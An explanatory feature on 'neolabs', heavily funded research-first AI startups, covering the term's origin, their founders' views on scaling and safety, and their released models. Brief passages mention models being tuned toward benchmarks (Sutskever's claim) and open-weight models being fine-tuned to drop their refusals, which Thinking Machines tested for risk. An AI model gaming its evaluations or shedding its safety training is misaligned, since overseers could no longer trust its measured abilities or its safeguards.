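# Neolabs: the research-first AI startups challenging OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

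## Where the word "neolab" came from and which companies it covers

A neolab is a new, heavily funded AI company, usually founded by well-known researchers, that puts long-term research before products. The term, which comes from the technology press of November 2025, distinguishes these startups from the incumbents, mainly OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection AI and Periodic Labs are among the best-known neolabs. The word has no official definition, and journalists' and investors' lists of neolabs overlap only partly.

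### Labs, scaling and compute

An AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains its own AI models. Most AI startups instead pay to use a lab's model and build a product around it. Training sets a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, and requires a lot of data and compute (the computing power used to train and run models). Labs compete to build frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time. The incumbents keep the parameters of their best models secret, whereas anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it.

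OpenAI began in 2015 as a small research group. After a few years of broader exploration, it committed to scaling, which means improving models by using more data, more compute and larger networks. Aaron Rosenberg and Rich Kotite of the venture capital firm Radical Ventures trace this decision, a gamble at the time, to OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever. He thought that a big enough network with enough data would acquire abilities that smaller, more carefully designed systems would not. The first three GPT models confirmed his view, and ChatGPT made it widely accepted in late 2022. Anthropic, which seven people from OpenAI founded in 2021, worked from the same belief.

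Scaling puts latecomers at a disadvantage, because if ability comes mostly from compute, whoever can pay for the most compute stays ahead. By late 2025, training one frontier-sized model cost hundreds of millions of dollars and might soon cost a billion, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025). The big cloud companies had mostly chosen their partners already (Microsoft had OpenAI, Amazon had Anthropic). Gavin Baker of the investment firm Atreides Management argued at an event held by The Information, a technology news site, that Google and Elon Musk's xAI had established models, many users supplying new data, and the supercomputers to keep improving. Karin Fronczke of Fidelity, which owns a stake in OpenAI, saw a similar advantage in OpenAI.

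The incumbents also have advantages besides money. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, point out that the incumbents buy so many chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, treats them as priority customers, and that Google has its own chips. They add that a lab without customers can put most of its compute into research. But that advantage looks smaller because OpenAI, with far more compute, seems to have already been using most of it for research and training. The research group Epoch AI estimated that running models for all purposes, including ChatGPT, took only 28% of OpenAI's compute, according to *The Agent Labs Thesis*, an essay in the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space.

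Investors backed the newcomers anyway. In *The Rise of Neolabs and The Talent Squeeze*, Likomanova gives two reasons. The first is that a failed lab still has its researchers, and a larger company may take them on in an acquihire, a deal to hire a startup's staff, often without buying the startup itself. The second is OpenAI's own past. Likomanova argues that between 2018 and 2022 OpenAI worked much as neolabs do now, as a well-funded place to do research, and that only ChatGPT made it a product business.

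### How the label spread

The Information was grouping these companies together months before the word "neolab" appeared. When OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati announced Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, the site discussed it alongside Safe Superintelligence as two companies that investors were backing despite their lack of revenue. The word appeared on November 11, 2025, in a story by Stephanie Palazzolo and Sri Muppidi for the same site about investors chasing "neolabs". A newsletter from The Information then described them as labs hoping to exploit approaches to AI models and research that they say the big developers may have overlooked. Its three examples were Isara, which works on agents (AI systems that carry out multistep tasks on their own), Humans&, which wants to build "human-centric AI", and a new lab cofounded by Richard Socher of the search company You.com.

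Latent Space credits Palazzolo with coining the word and the investor Deedy Das with adopting and boosting it. No earlier use has come to light, but she may not have coined it. The site's own newsletters refer to "so-called" neolabs and to labs "dubbed" neolabs, and reporters often write this way about a word they have picked up from somebody else. It is safer to say that the November story put the word into circulation.

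The reporters who introduced the word "neolab" had not settled which companies it covered. On November 12 The Information said that the group had raised $2.5 billion. That total can only be right for a narrow group, presumably the newest companies, because Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion in July and Reflection another $2 billion in October. Yet a follow-up by Palazzolo in The Information, about Nvidia's habit of investing in neolabs, used Reflection as its first example, along with the startup Poolside.

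Kahn and Goldman used "neo labs", as two words, on January 16, 2026, for new companies building general-purpose models. Later that month, Kate Clark of the Wall Street Journal brought the word to a wider audience. Her story, reposted in *Billion-Dollar AI Startups With No Products, No Revenues, Eager Investors* (Low, 2026), describes neolabs as startups that put long-term research and new models ahead of immediate profit, and says there are dozens of them. It includes all four companies named at the start of this section, as well as Humans&. *Billion-Dollar AI Unicorns With No Revenue or Products* (McIntyre, 2026) treats Clark's story as possible evidence of a bubble.

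Clark's main example doesn't quite fit the usual picture of famous researchers starting their own companies. Ben Spector, 25, left a Stanford doctorate to start Flapping Airplanes with his brother Asher and Aidan Smith, 21. The company avoids bidding for famous researchers and recruits people who would otherwise have begun a PhD or joined a trading firm. One of its first 11 employees was still in high school.

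### The four main companies

| Company | Founded | Founders (previous employer) | Declared aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou (Google DeepMind) | Open-weight models |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Levy (OpenAI); Daniel Gross (Apple) | Safe superintelligence, as its only product |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | Mira Murati, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and others (OpenAI) | General-purpose models; few details at launch |
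| Periodic Labs | 2025 | Liam Fedus (OpenAI); Ekin Dogus Cubuk (Google DeepMind) | AI that automates discovery in the physical sciences |

The founding months of the first three companies come from *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, an essay by the forecasting company FutureSearch. Two of the four companies were founded more than a year before the label appeared. Safe Superintelligence is the purest example of a neolab. Hetzner (2024) reported that when Sutskever announced the company, its name was also its mission and its whole product plan. It intended to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, without selling anything along the way, a plan known as the "straight shot".

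Periodic Labs differs from the other neolabs. Its founders have the standard background, according to *Building an AI Physicist* (Midha, Fedus and Cubuk, 2025), but the company pairs its models with automated laboratories that run physical experiments. Contrary Research says the company's guiding goal is a high-temperature superconductor, a material that carries current without resistance at temperatures far above those that ordinary superconductors need.

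The founders' column lists who started each company, but several of them have since left. Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta. Andrew Tulloch, a Thinking Machines cofounder, also went to Meta in late 2025, and Zoph and Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026.

### Which companies count

Rosenberg and Kotite, writing for Radical Ventures in about June 2026, define a neolab as a startup focused on long-term technical breakthroughs, typically with founders from leading industrial or academic labs. They count more than 40. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni, in GeekWire, never uses the word and goes by something easier to check. Etzioni lists twelve "Virgin Unicorns", AI labs with a valuation above a billion dollars and no product or revenue. (A company's valuation is the price of the whole, implied by what investors paid for a share of it.) Set beside the companies that The Information's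 newsletters named in November 2025, the results look like this:

| Company | The Information | Radical Ventures | Etzioni in GeekWire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans& | Named | Not named | Included |
| AMI Labs | Not named | Example, under world models | Included |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Not named | Example, under reinforcement learning | Included |
| Periodic Labs | Not named | Only in the firm's own portfolio list | Left out |
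| Physical Intelligence (robotics) | Not named | Not named | Included |
| Unconventional AI (chips) | Not named | Not named | Included |
| Ricursive Intelligence (chip design) | Not named | Only in the firm's own portfolio list | Included |

Some of the gaps only reflect timing. Former Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun's AMI Labs and former DeepMind researcher David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence both date from late 2025, so The Information could hardly have given them much coverage. Other gaps come from how each author sorts companies. Rosenberg and Kotite group their examples by research direction. They put AMI under world models, which predict the next state of an environment instead of the next word of a text. They put Ineffable under reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward instead of by imitating examples. Humans&, a company with a view about how people and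 AI should work together, has no obvious place in that scheme.

Etzioni's test covers robotics and chip companies because it doesn't depend on what a company is trying to build. Its weakness is that companies can stop qualifying when they release models. Thinking Machines and World Labs, which makes models of three-dimensional space, are on the list only because Etzioni treats what they offered at the time as limited research releases. Thinking Machines and Reflection have since released models, and FutureSearch still calls both of them neolabs. The test's distinction still matters to outsiders, because a company with no released model has no model card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its training, tests and known risks. Such a company also has less reason to publish a safety framework, which sets out how it tests for dangerous abilities and what it does when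 it finds them.

Etzioni's omission of Periodic Labs is harder to explain. The company fits Rosenberg and Kotite's definition as well as any other, and Clark names it, but Etzioni gives no reason for leaving it out.

The venture firm NEA nearly reverses this classification. In *The Neolab Wild West*, Joshi, Faulkner and colleagues (2026) describe the promising neolabs as specialists that own data from one field, train their models in that field by reinforcement learning, and can reliably check the answers, for example by measuring whether a molecule binds to its target. Their examples include Isomorphic Labs in biotechnology, CuspAI in materials and Prior Labs, whose models work on tables of data. They class Safe Superintelligence and Humans& as "frontier generalist" companies, alongside OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Periodic Labs, which Etzioni omits, would be close to their ideal case. Their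 usage is inconsistent, however, because they also describe a "Neolab market" dominated by OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence.

Both firms invest in neolabs. NEA has backed CuspAI and World Labs, and Radical Ventures has backed World Labs and Periodic Labs. Each firm's article ends by inviting neolab founders to get in touch, so their definitions partly describe what they would like to fund. Classifications can also be inconsistent within one firm. Likomanova, who works at Radical Ventures, counts the French company Mistral as a neolab but calls its Canadian rival Cohere, in which Radical has invested, a "later-stage" frontier company.

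FutureSearch more usefully objects that the category mixes two kinds of business. Its example is Discovery Loop, which former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean founded in August 2026 to automate research. FutureSearch expects the company to run mainly on other labs' frontier models, at least at first, whereas Safe Superintelligence and Reflection must eventually train their own. The incumbents' lead in compute is much less of an obstacle for a company that uses other labs' models.

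### The "agent lab" objection

Latent Space objected to the word soon after it appeared, arguing in an essay that being new is neither a business plan nor an investment thesis. It made the same objection to "neocloud", a name for new companies that rent out AI chips. It proposed "agent lab" instead, a term that indicates the business plan. Agent labs mainly research and sell agents, while model labs mainly research and sell models. Its examples of agent labs include the coding tool Cursor, the search company Perplexity, the customer-service company Sierra, and teams inside the incumbents, such as the one behind Anthropic's Claude Code.

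An agent lab builds a product before it works on a model, while a neolab starts with the model. Magic.dev, the essay's example of a neolab, raised $100 million to work on a model for very long inputs. Cursor started from a copy of an existing code editor and spent two years learning what its users needed before it worked on a model. Prices also differ. A model lab sells into a market where the cost of a given ability keeps falling, and its $20 subscribers complain about usage limits. An agent lab can charge $2,000 a month, or charge by results, if its agent replaces measurable human work.

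This is a fair complaint about the name. The companies won't stay new, and investors learn nothing from the word. But "agent lab" can't replace "neolab", because it covers other companies, mostly ones that already have customers, and Latent Space itself calls the two trends orthogonal. It would also be hard to name neolabs after a business plan when they haven't settled on one. The two groups overlap more than the essay suggests. Isara, one of the first three companies to be called neolabs, is an agent startup, and Joshi and colleagues use Factory AI, whose coding agents learn from each job a customer gives them, to illustrate what a neolab does.

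## What the founders say about research and safety

Neolabs have no common business plan, but their founders give research reasons for starting new companies. Some argue that scaling current methods won't be enough. Others object mainly to who controls frontier models, and they train their own models much as the incumbents do.

### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence argued against relying on scaling in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 25. He divides recent history into an age of research, from 2012 to 2020, and an age of scaling, from 2020 to 2025, give or take a few years. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to spend money. Putting more data and compute into pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge mass of text, reliably produced a better model. But data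 is finite, and Sutskever doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thinks the field is back in an age of research, "just with big computers".

Sutskever's main evidence is that models do much better on tests than at work. A model that passes very hard tests may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He suspects that companies, perhaps without meaning to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want a new model to pass. He compares the resulting model to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and says a student who also does well after 100 hours will probably have the better career.

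Sutskever calls this a failure of generalization, the ability to apply what one has learned to new situations. People generalize far better than models, and evolution may explain part of the difference. Our ancestors needed vision and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people may be born with a head start in both. But mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, and people still learn them reliably. Sutskever infers that people have a better way of learning, and that machines could have it too. He has ideas about how, but says that AI researchers can no longer discuss them freely.

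Sutskever does discuss one related idea, the value function. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and it learns nothing until then. A value function estimates along the way how well things are going, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. People seem to have a very robust one, which is how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours without a score for every move. But Sutskever doesn't think this is the whole answer, because he expects training without a value function could reach the same results more slowly.

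Safe Superintelligence has much less money than the incumbents, so its plan also depends on good ideas being cheap to test. Sutskever pointed out that the researchers who developed the transformer, the 2017 design that underlies today's language models, used no more than 64 chips for any one experiment. His company had raised $3 billion and had no product to run. Patel replied that OpenAI, by public estimates, was spending $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever answered that the incumbents spread their compute over many projects. That may be true, but he also agreed with Patel that the transformer caught on only as people tested it with more compute.

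Sutskever would be wrong if models built with current methods came to learn unfamiliar jobs as quickly and reliably as people do. Even if he is right about the problem, his company could fail because its own ideas may not work. He admits this and calls the company "an attempt". In the interview he predicted that current methods would go some distance and then "peter out". He later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" will still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). That version is harder to refute because steady progress by the incumbents no longer counts against it.

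He also had second thoughts about the straight shot. When Patel asked whether it was still the plan, he said "Maybe." He thought it would keep the company out of a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, but that it might take too long. He had also come to think that people need to see powerful AI, not just read about it, to prepare for it. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually and in advance, which he said might change the company's plans.

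The two plans differ less than they seem to, because Sutskever describes superintelligence as something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job, rather than as a finished expert. Even a straight shot would therefore end in a gradual release. The company has to decide how capable its first public system should be.

### Who gets to shape the models

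*The Future Worth Building Is Human*, a 2026 essay from Thinking Machines, argues that much of the knowledge people use at work is tacit, local and always changing, such as a chef's sense of what a particular restaurant needs. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a similar argument against central planning. The essay applies it to AI and concludes that a few labs can't collect all this knowledge in one model. It says organizations should therefore be able to retrain models themselves, because prompts change a model's superficial behavior but not its deeper habits. The company is also working on models that people can interrupt and correct live.

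This continues the plan Thinking Machines announced at its launch, when it said it would publish papers and code often, make AI easier to customize, and build systems that work with people instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. It also promised frontier models in fields such as science and programming. When it released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, it acknowledged that stronger models existed and emphasized customization instead, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

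The company accepts that intelligence alone is enough in chess and mathematics, where the goal is fixed and nothing relevant is hidden. Its argument would fail if most other work were similar, or if one general model with access to a firm's documents did as well as a customized one. An AI can also work inside every firm at once, whereas Hayek's planners had to rely on reports from far away. Patel raised this possibility with Sutskever, suggesting that copies of one model could learn every job in the economy and pool what they learn. Sutskever called the argument valid but said he had a strong intuition that companies would specialize instead.

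Thinking Machines also criticizes labs for training each new model on the output of the last, which passes the same traits to every generation. But according to Axios, in Inkling's final training phase Thinking Machines used data from other companies' open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. Inkling may therefore have inherited some of those models' traits.

Reflection's founders see a gap in the market. *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam* (Forlini, 2026) notes that China dominates open models. The leading American labs mostly keep their best models closed, so anyone who wants a strong model they can run and modify themselves may have to use a Chinese one. Reflection wants Western open models to become "the obvious choice" for developers worldwide, according to its announcement in eWeek's *Ex-DeepMind Staff Raise $2B to Challenge China's AI Edge*.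 In October 2026, chief executive Misha Laskin told customers that intelligence has to be open for anyone to own it, as quoted in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2* (Constantin, 2026).

Reflection AI's plan doesn't require a new way of training models. The company says on its website that "reinforcement learning at scale" will unlock the next frontier, which is close to what the incumbents believe. Its *A Path to Superintelligence* argued that an AI able to program on its own would lead to superintelligence, because the same advances would carry over to other computer work. Openness wasn't part of the original pitch, and Turing Post notes that the investor Lightspeed didn't mention it when announcing its investment in March 2025. By October, openness was Reflection's main message.

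Reflection's argument would fail if customers didn't care where an open model came from, or if other Western companies met the demand. Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and Meta already offer open models. Reflection also has to build a very good one. In *Inside Reflection* (Heath, 2026), cofounder Ioannis Antonoglou said the company hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model that year. FutureSearch gives it an 11% chance of having the best one at any point before 2028.

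### Experiments as a source of reward

Periodic Labs agrees with Sutskever that current training lacks something, but thinks the missing ingredient is new data. Cofounder Liam Fedus argues that AI models have exhausted the internet's supply of text and code, according to Maginative's *Periodic Labs launches with $300M to build an “AI scientist”*. More thinking won't supply new data, because somebody has to check ideas against reality. Contrary Research writes that many of the most valuable facts in science aren't written down because nobody has run the experiments.

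Periodic therefore wants experiments to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. A model predicts that a combination of ingredients will produce a material with a certain property. Robots mix the powders and heat them, instruments measure the result, and the model learns from whether its prediction was right. In its launch text, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab* (2025), Periodic says its laboratories will also produce valuable negative results, which scientists seldom publish.

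If Periodic's robots fail to make a predicted material, the prediction may be wrong, or the material may exist and need a different recipe. The venture firm a16z, an investor in Periodic, therefore overstates the case when it claims that after making a material "you know definitively whether you were right". Experiments are also much slower than the automatic checks that models learn from in programming. Periodic's approach would be unnecessary if models trained on existing text and simulations found new materials just as well, and it would fail if the laboratories produced too little reliable data to improve a model.

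Two other neolab founders want a more radical change in how models learn. Yann LeCun of AMI Labs thinks predicting words is the wrong foundation for AI and wants to build on world models instead. David Silver of Ineffable Intelligence wants AI to learn mainly from its own experience, because a system that imitates people depends on what people already know. Periodic's approach is similar to Silver's, although its models start with human text.

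### Whether scaling is enough

The incumbents' progress in 2026 is the main evidence against the skeptics. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend, according to Epoch's newsletter that month.

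The incumbents' models have also solved famous problems in mathematics. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's construction completely new. After this, it is hard to argue that current methods can't produce original ideas.

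Sutskever's claim was narrower. A proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can check it, so mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. Success there doesn't mean that a model can learn an unfamiliar job from a few examples and some advice. The incumbents' progress shows that they haven't stalled, but it didn't come from scaling alone. They also employ many researchers who improve their methods, so it's unclear from these results how much of the progress came from compute.

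Another result from Epoch supports the neolabs' case. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. At least in this test, human researchers' ideas were still valuable. But incumbents employ human researchers too, so the result doesn't show that the next important idea will come from a neolab.

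### What the companies promise about safety

When Safe Superintelligence launched in 2024, it promised to treat safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems, and to advance capabilities as fast as possible "while making sure our safety always remains ahead". It didn't say how it would measure either, or what it would do if safety fell behind.

Sutskever's interview with Patel helps explain why he puts the two together. An AI has to learn human values and then act on them in new situations. He suggests both steps are fragile because models generalize badly, so better generalization might make AI safer. But it would also make AI more powerful, and he says that power is "the whole problem".

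He also told Patel that he would like companies to build an AI "robustly aligned to care about sentient life". He thinks this may be easier than making an AI care about humans alone, because the AI will be sentient itself and may understand others the same way it understands itself, as people seem to. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, so such a system might not put humans first. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best goal. He would also like some limit on the power of the strongest systems, but doesn't know how to impose one.

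Thinking Machines made three more specific commitments at launch. It would keep a high safety bar by preventing misuse of its released models while giving users as much freedom as possible. It would share its methods for building safe AI with the industry, and it would help outside researchers work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend, by sharing code, data and model specifications. The company later decided to release open weights, which makes misuse harder to prevent because users can train a downloaded model to stop refusing harmful requests.

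In its mission statement, which Forlini quotes, Reflection argues that letting anyone inspect a system makes it safer, because more researchers can find its weaknesses and improve its safeguards. In October 2025 the company rejected "security through obscurity" but acknowledged that people could misuse open models, according to eeNews Europe.

No comparable promise from Periodic is publicly known. Its founders talk about discovery. The company is building AI that chooses and runs physical experiments, so it would be useful to know which substances its laboratories won't make, even if looking for superconductors may seem to raise fewer safety questions.

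### Objections and replies

One objection to neolabs is that every new competitor gives the others a reason to move faster and test less. Sutskever replies that a company without products can stay out of the race. He also expects rivals to cooperate more on safety once AI feels powerful, and sees joint work by OpenAI and Anthropic as a small first step. But he told Patel that if one company built an AI that learned as people do, the others would know it was possible and try to work out how. So if Safe Superintelligence succeeds, it may start a new race.

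Defenders of neolabs also argue that having only a few labs is dangerous. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining a handful of secretive companies. Thinking Machines adds that if one lab decides the values of everyone's AI, somebody can capture that lab. These are good reasons to spread access and knowledge, but they don't show that more competition would leave enough time for safety. They are also weak arguments for Safe Superintelligence, which is secretive too.

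Its secrecy is a separate problem. i-SCOOP, a technology site, points out that only the company can see whether its safety work is ahead, because it has published no model cards or outside evaluations. The research institute Ai2 argues that trust requires evidence that independent researchers can examine, including training data and code as well as the model. When Patel asked how machines could learn as people do, Sutskever said only that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. He may have good reasons to protect a training method, but they wouldn't justify preventing outsiders from testing the safety of the resulting systems. His own view that people need to see powerful AI is a good argument for giving outsiders access to it.

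Open-weight models are easier to inspect, but nobody can recall them once they are released. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* accepts this and proposes widening access in stages. Selected defenders would use a model first, then the public would get monitored access, and the company would release the weights only if the evidence supported it. *Beyond the Binary*, a February 2026 report, similarly recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Thinking Machines is also studying whether developers can remove dangerous knowledge from the training data. Early results are promising, but a capable model might infer the missing knowledge. The company admits that it hasn't settled what evidence a model needs to move to the next stage, and plans to publish a fuller framework.

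Nvidia, an investor in Reflection, defends open weights by comparing them to open-source software. Its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that safety may depend on letting more people test and strengthen models. There is some evidence for this, since studying open weights helped researchers learn how easily users can remove a model's refusals. But the comparison is imperfect because users can protect themselves from a flaw in a program by installing the fixed version, while a criminal with a dangerous model can keep the old copy.

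For now, the best defense of these releases is that they add little danger. Thinking Machines trained versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests and found them no more dangerous than open models that people could already download. That defense works only for companies whose models are no more capable than existing open ones, so Reflection would lose it if it achieved its aim of building the world's most powerful open-weight model.

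## What the companies have released

As of early December 2026, only two of the four main neolabs are known to have released models that outsiders can test. Thinking Machines has released several open-weight models and a training service, and Reflection has released one open-weight model, Beam. No model or experimental result from Periodic Labs or Safe Superintelligence is publicly known.

### Tinker and live interaction

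Thinking Machines launched its first product, Tinker, in October 2025. Tinker is a service for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further to change its behavior. Fine-tuning a large model normally takes a cluster of expensive chips and engineers to keep it running. A Tinker customer instead chooses an open-weight model and writes a program that directs the training remotely. The program sends examples to Thinking Machines, whose computers calculate how far the model's answers fall short and adjust its parameters slightly. The customer then looks at the new answers, changes the examples or scoring formula if necessary, and repeats the process.

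Customers therefore control the training, while the company keeps the model on its own machines. Thinking Machines describes such services as a stage between selling a model's answers and publishing its weights, because the provider can monitor customers, maintain safeguards and cut off anyone who misuses the service. These controls are useful for a model that is available nowhere else, but they matter much less for the open-weight models that Tinker offers, because anyone whom Thinking Machines turns away can download the same weights and train them elsewhere. By August 2026, those models included Chinese ones such as Kimi K2.6.

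Tinker lets organizations retrain models themselves, as the company argues they should. Nobody seems to have published a comparison between customers' retrained models and a strong general one, so it isn't clear that the company is right.

The company has also published research on models that people can interrupt. A typical voice assistant waits for the user to stop talking, works out an answer and then speaks, so it misses whatever happens in the meantime. Particle.news' *Thinking Machines Introduces Interaction Models for Real-Time, Multimodal AI* describes a different design, which the company tried in a research model called TML-Interaction-Small. The model divides a conversation into 200-millisecond slices and alternates between taking in input and responding. Sound and video go straight into the main network, without separate networks to translate them first. A second, slower model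 works on harder problems in the background while the fast one keeps the conversation going.

Thinking Machines reported a response time of about 0.4 seconds, or two slices. It also reported much higher accuracy than OpenAI's GPT Realtime-2 on tests that depend on timing, such as counting actions as they happen. The results come from the company's own benchmarks, and nobody outside the company had verified them when it announced the work. They also provide little evidence that people get better work out of a model they can interrupt, which is the company's main claim.

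### Inkling

Anyone can download, modify and sell Thinking Machines' first general-purpose model, Inkling, under the Apache 2.0 license. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes a model that accepts text, images and audio and answers in text. It has 975 billion parameters but uses only 41 billion for each token (a word or piece of a word). For each token, it selects six of 256 small networks, known as experts, and also uses two that are always active. Inkling therefore needs much less computation than its size suggests, but the full version still requires two terabytes of chip memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips. A compressed version needs 600 gigabytes, so few people could run even that at home.

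The card also compares Inkling with other models. The table below sets it beside two Chinese open-weight models and one of the incumbents' best models at the time:

| Test | Inkling | Kimi K2.5 | GLM 5.2 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only (very hard academic questions) | 29.7% | 29.4% | 40.1% | 53.3% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 77.6% | 76.8% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
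| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 63.8% | 51.3% | 82.7% | 84.6% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 43.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 68.3% |

Inkling was well behind Claude Fable 5 on all four tests and behind GLM 5.2 on three. Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5's output in the final phase of training, but Inkling did much better than Kimi on the command line, so the company evidently did more than copy another model's abilities. Willison, a programmer who tried Inkling at its release, thought it looked competitive with China's open models and welcomed a new American contender.

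Two weeks later the company released Inkling-Small, which has 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at a time. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model* reports that the smaller model scored within one point of Inkling on an index of general ability from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It beat Inkling on several coding and reasoning tests but did worse on factual knowledge and agent tasks. This is modest evidence for the neolabs' belief that better methods can make up for less compute, though only at a level of ability that the incumbents had already passed.

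Thinking Machines has since released Inkling 2 Small, which FutureSearch names among the open models that Reflection must now beat. In November 2026, Thinking Machines also released Inkling 2 Mini, which can run on a laptop. But Axios points out that releasing Inkling openly doesn't commit the company to opening later models, and that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

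### Beam 1.0

Reflection previewed Beam on October 5, 2026, and released the weights on October 16. The model has 501 billion parameters, about half as many as Inkling. *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company also released its recipes for post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on a large amount of text into a useful assistant or agent. Other developers can therefore study Reflection's post-training methods as well as the model.

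Reflection promotes Beam mainly as cheap to use. Developers usually advertise a price per token, but the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens the model needs to finish it. A model that costs twice as much per token but needs a third as many does the same job for two-thirds of the price. Reflection trained Beam to finish tasks in far fewer tokens than other models its size (Marshall, 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The company claims that Beam needs three to four times less compute to run (Pogorelec, 2026, *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests*).

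Outsiders can check this claim because they have the weights. They would need to count failures too, since a cheap attempt isn't a saving if somebody has to repeat or repair the work. That matters for Beam because it trails the best open models on coding tests, as Pogorelec's title indicates. By the companies' own figures, Beam scores below the top Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1. So does Meta's Muse Spark Open, a larger American model that came out the day before Beam, as Marshall reports.

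### The two companies on one scale

Inkling scored 41 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out, and Beam scored 30 three months later, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed the scale in between. FutureSearch puts Inkling at about 25 on the new scale. On that basis, Beam is about five points ahead of Inkling. It is 24 points behind the fifth-place model, which scores 54.

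FutureSearch ranks Beam tenth among open-weight models alone. Reflection had hoped to release the world's most powerful open-weight model in 2026, so its first attempt fell well short. Both companies built a usable large model within about two and a half years of their founding, but neither has shown that it can catch up with the incumbents.

An index like this is a fair way to judge Reflection, which wants to compete with other general-purpose models. It's less fair to Thinking Machines, because it tests Inkling before any customer has retrained it and doesn't measure how quickly an interaction model responds. It would miss other neolabs' work entirely. FutureSearch notes that a text leaderboard can't measure the world models that Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is building. Those models should help robots do better in unfamiliar places, which requires a separate test.

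### Periodic Labs and the missing experiments

Periodic Labs' product is meant to be discoveries, so the company would also score poorly on a text index even if its plan were working. No new material, experimental data or model from Periodic is known so far. The company has been publicly known only since the autumn of 2025, and a laboratory takes time to build, so the lack of known results isn't surprising yet.

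Periodic would need more than a long list of predicted materials to show that its approach works. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that a robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists examined the published data and concluded that none of the materials was new. Part of the problem was that software had identified the products from their X-ray patterns, which can be very similar for different arrangements of the same atoms.

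To establish that it had found a superconductor, Periodic would have to publish the recipe and show that the material loses all electrical resistance and expels magnetic fields below a certain temperature. Another laboratory would then have to make the material and get the same result. To show that its AI had helped, Periodic would also have to compare, for example, the number of experiments the model needed with the number an ordinary search would have taken. A useful material found by luck wouldn't support the company's theory about how models should learn.

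### The August rumors about Safe Superintelligence

Many people expected Safe Superintelligence to release its first model in August 2026. The Chinese AI news site 机器之心 traced the rumor in *Ilya新模型要来了* (2026). Early that month Gavin Baker, whose firm Atreides has invested in the company, said on a podcast that a model would come out in August. On August 25 Martin Casado of a16z, another investor, said on social media that he had access to a new model and that it would be the most important release of the year. Casado didn't name it, but within hours people linked it to Safe Superintelligence. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported the next day that Baker expected the launch by early the following week.

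No public release has been reported since then. In an article updated after Beam came out in October, FutureSearch still describes Safe Superintelligence as deliberately shipping nothing. Baker may have been wrong about the date, or the company may have changed its plans. Public sources don't establish which model Casado had used.

According to the rumors, Safe Superintelligence had found a way for a model to update its parameters as it reads. Ordinary models stop learning when their training ends. They can use a document during a conversation, but their parameters stay the same and they keep nothing afterward. The rumored method would fit Sutskever's idea of an AI that learns on the job. Globes adds that earlier attempts had made models forget what they knew or lose their safety training, and that the company was thought to have solved this problem.

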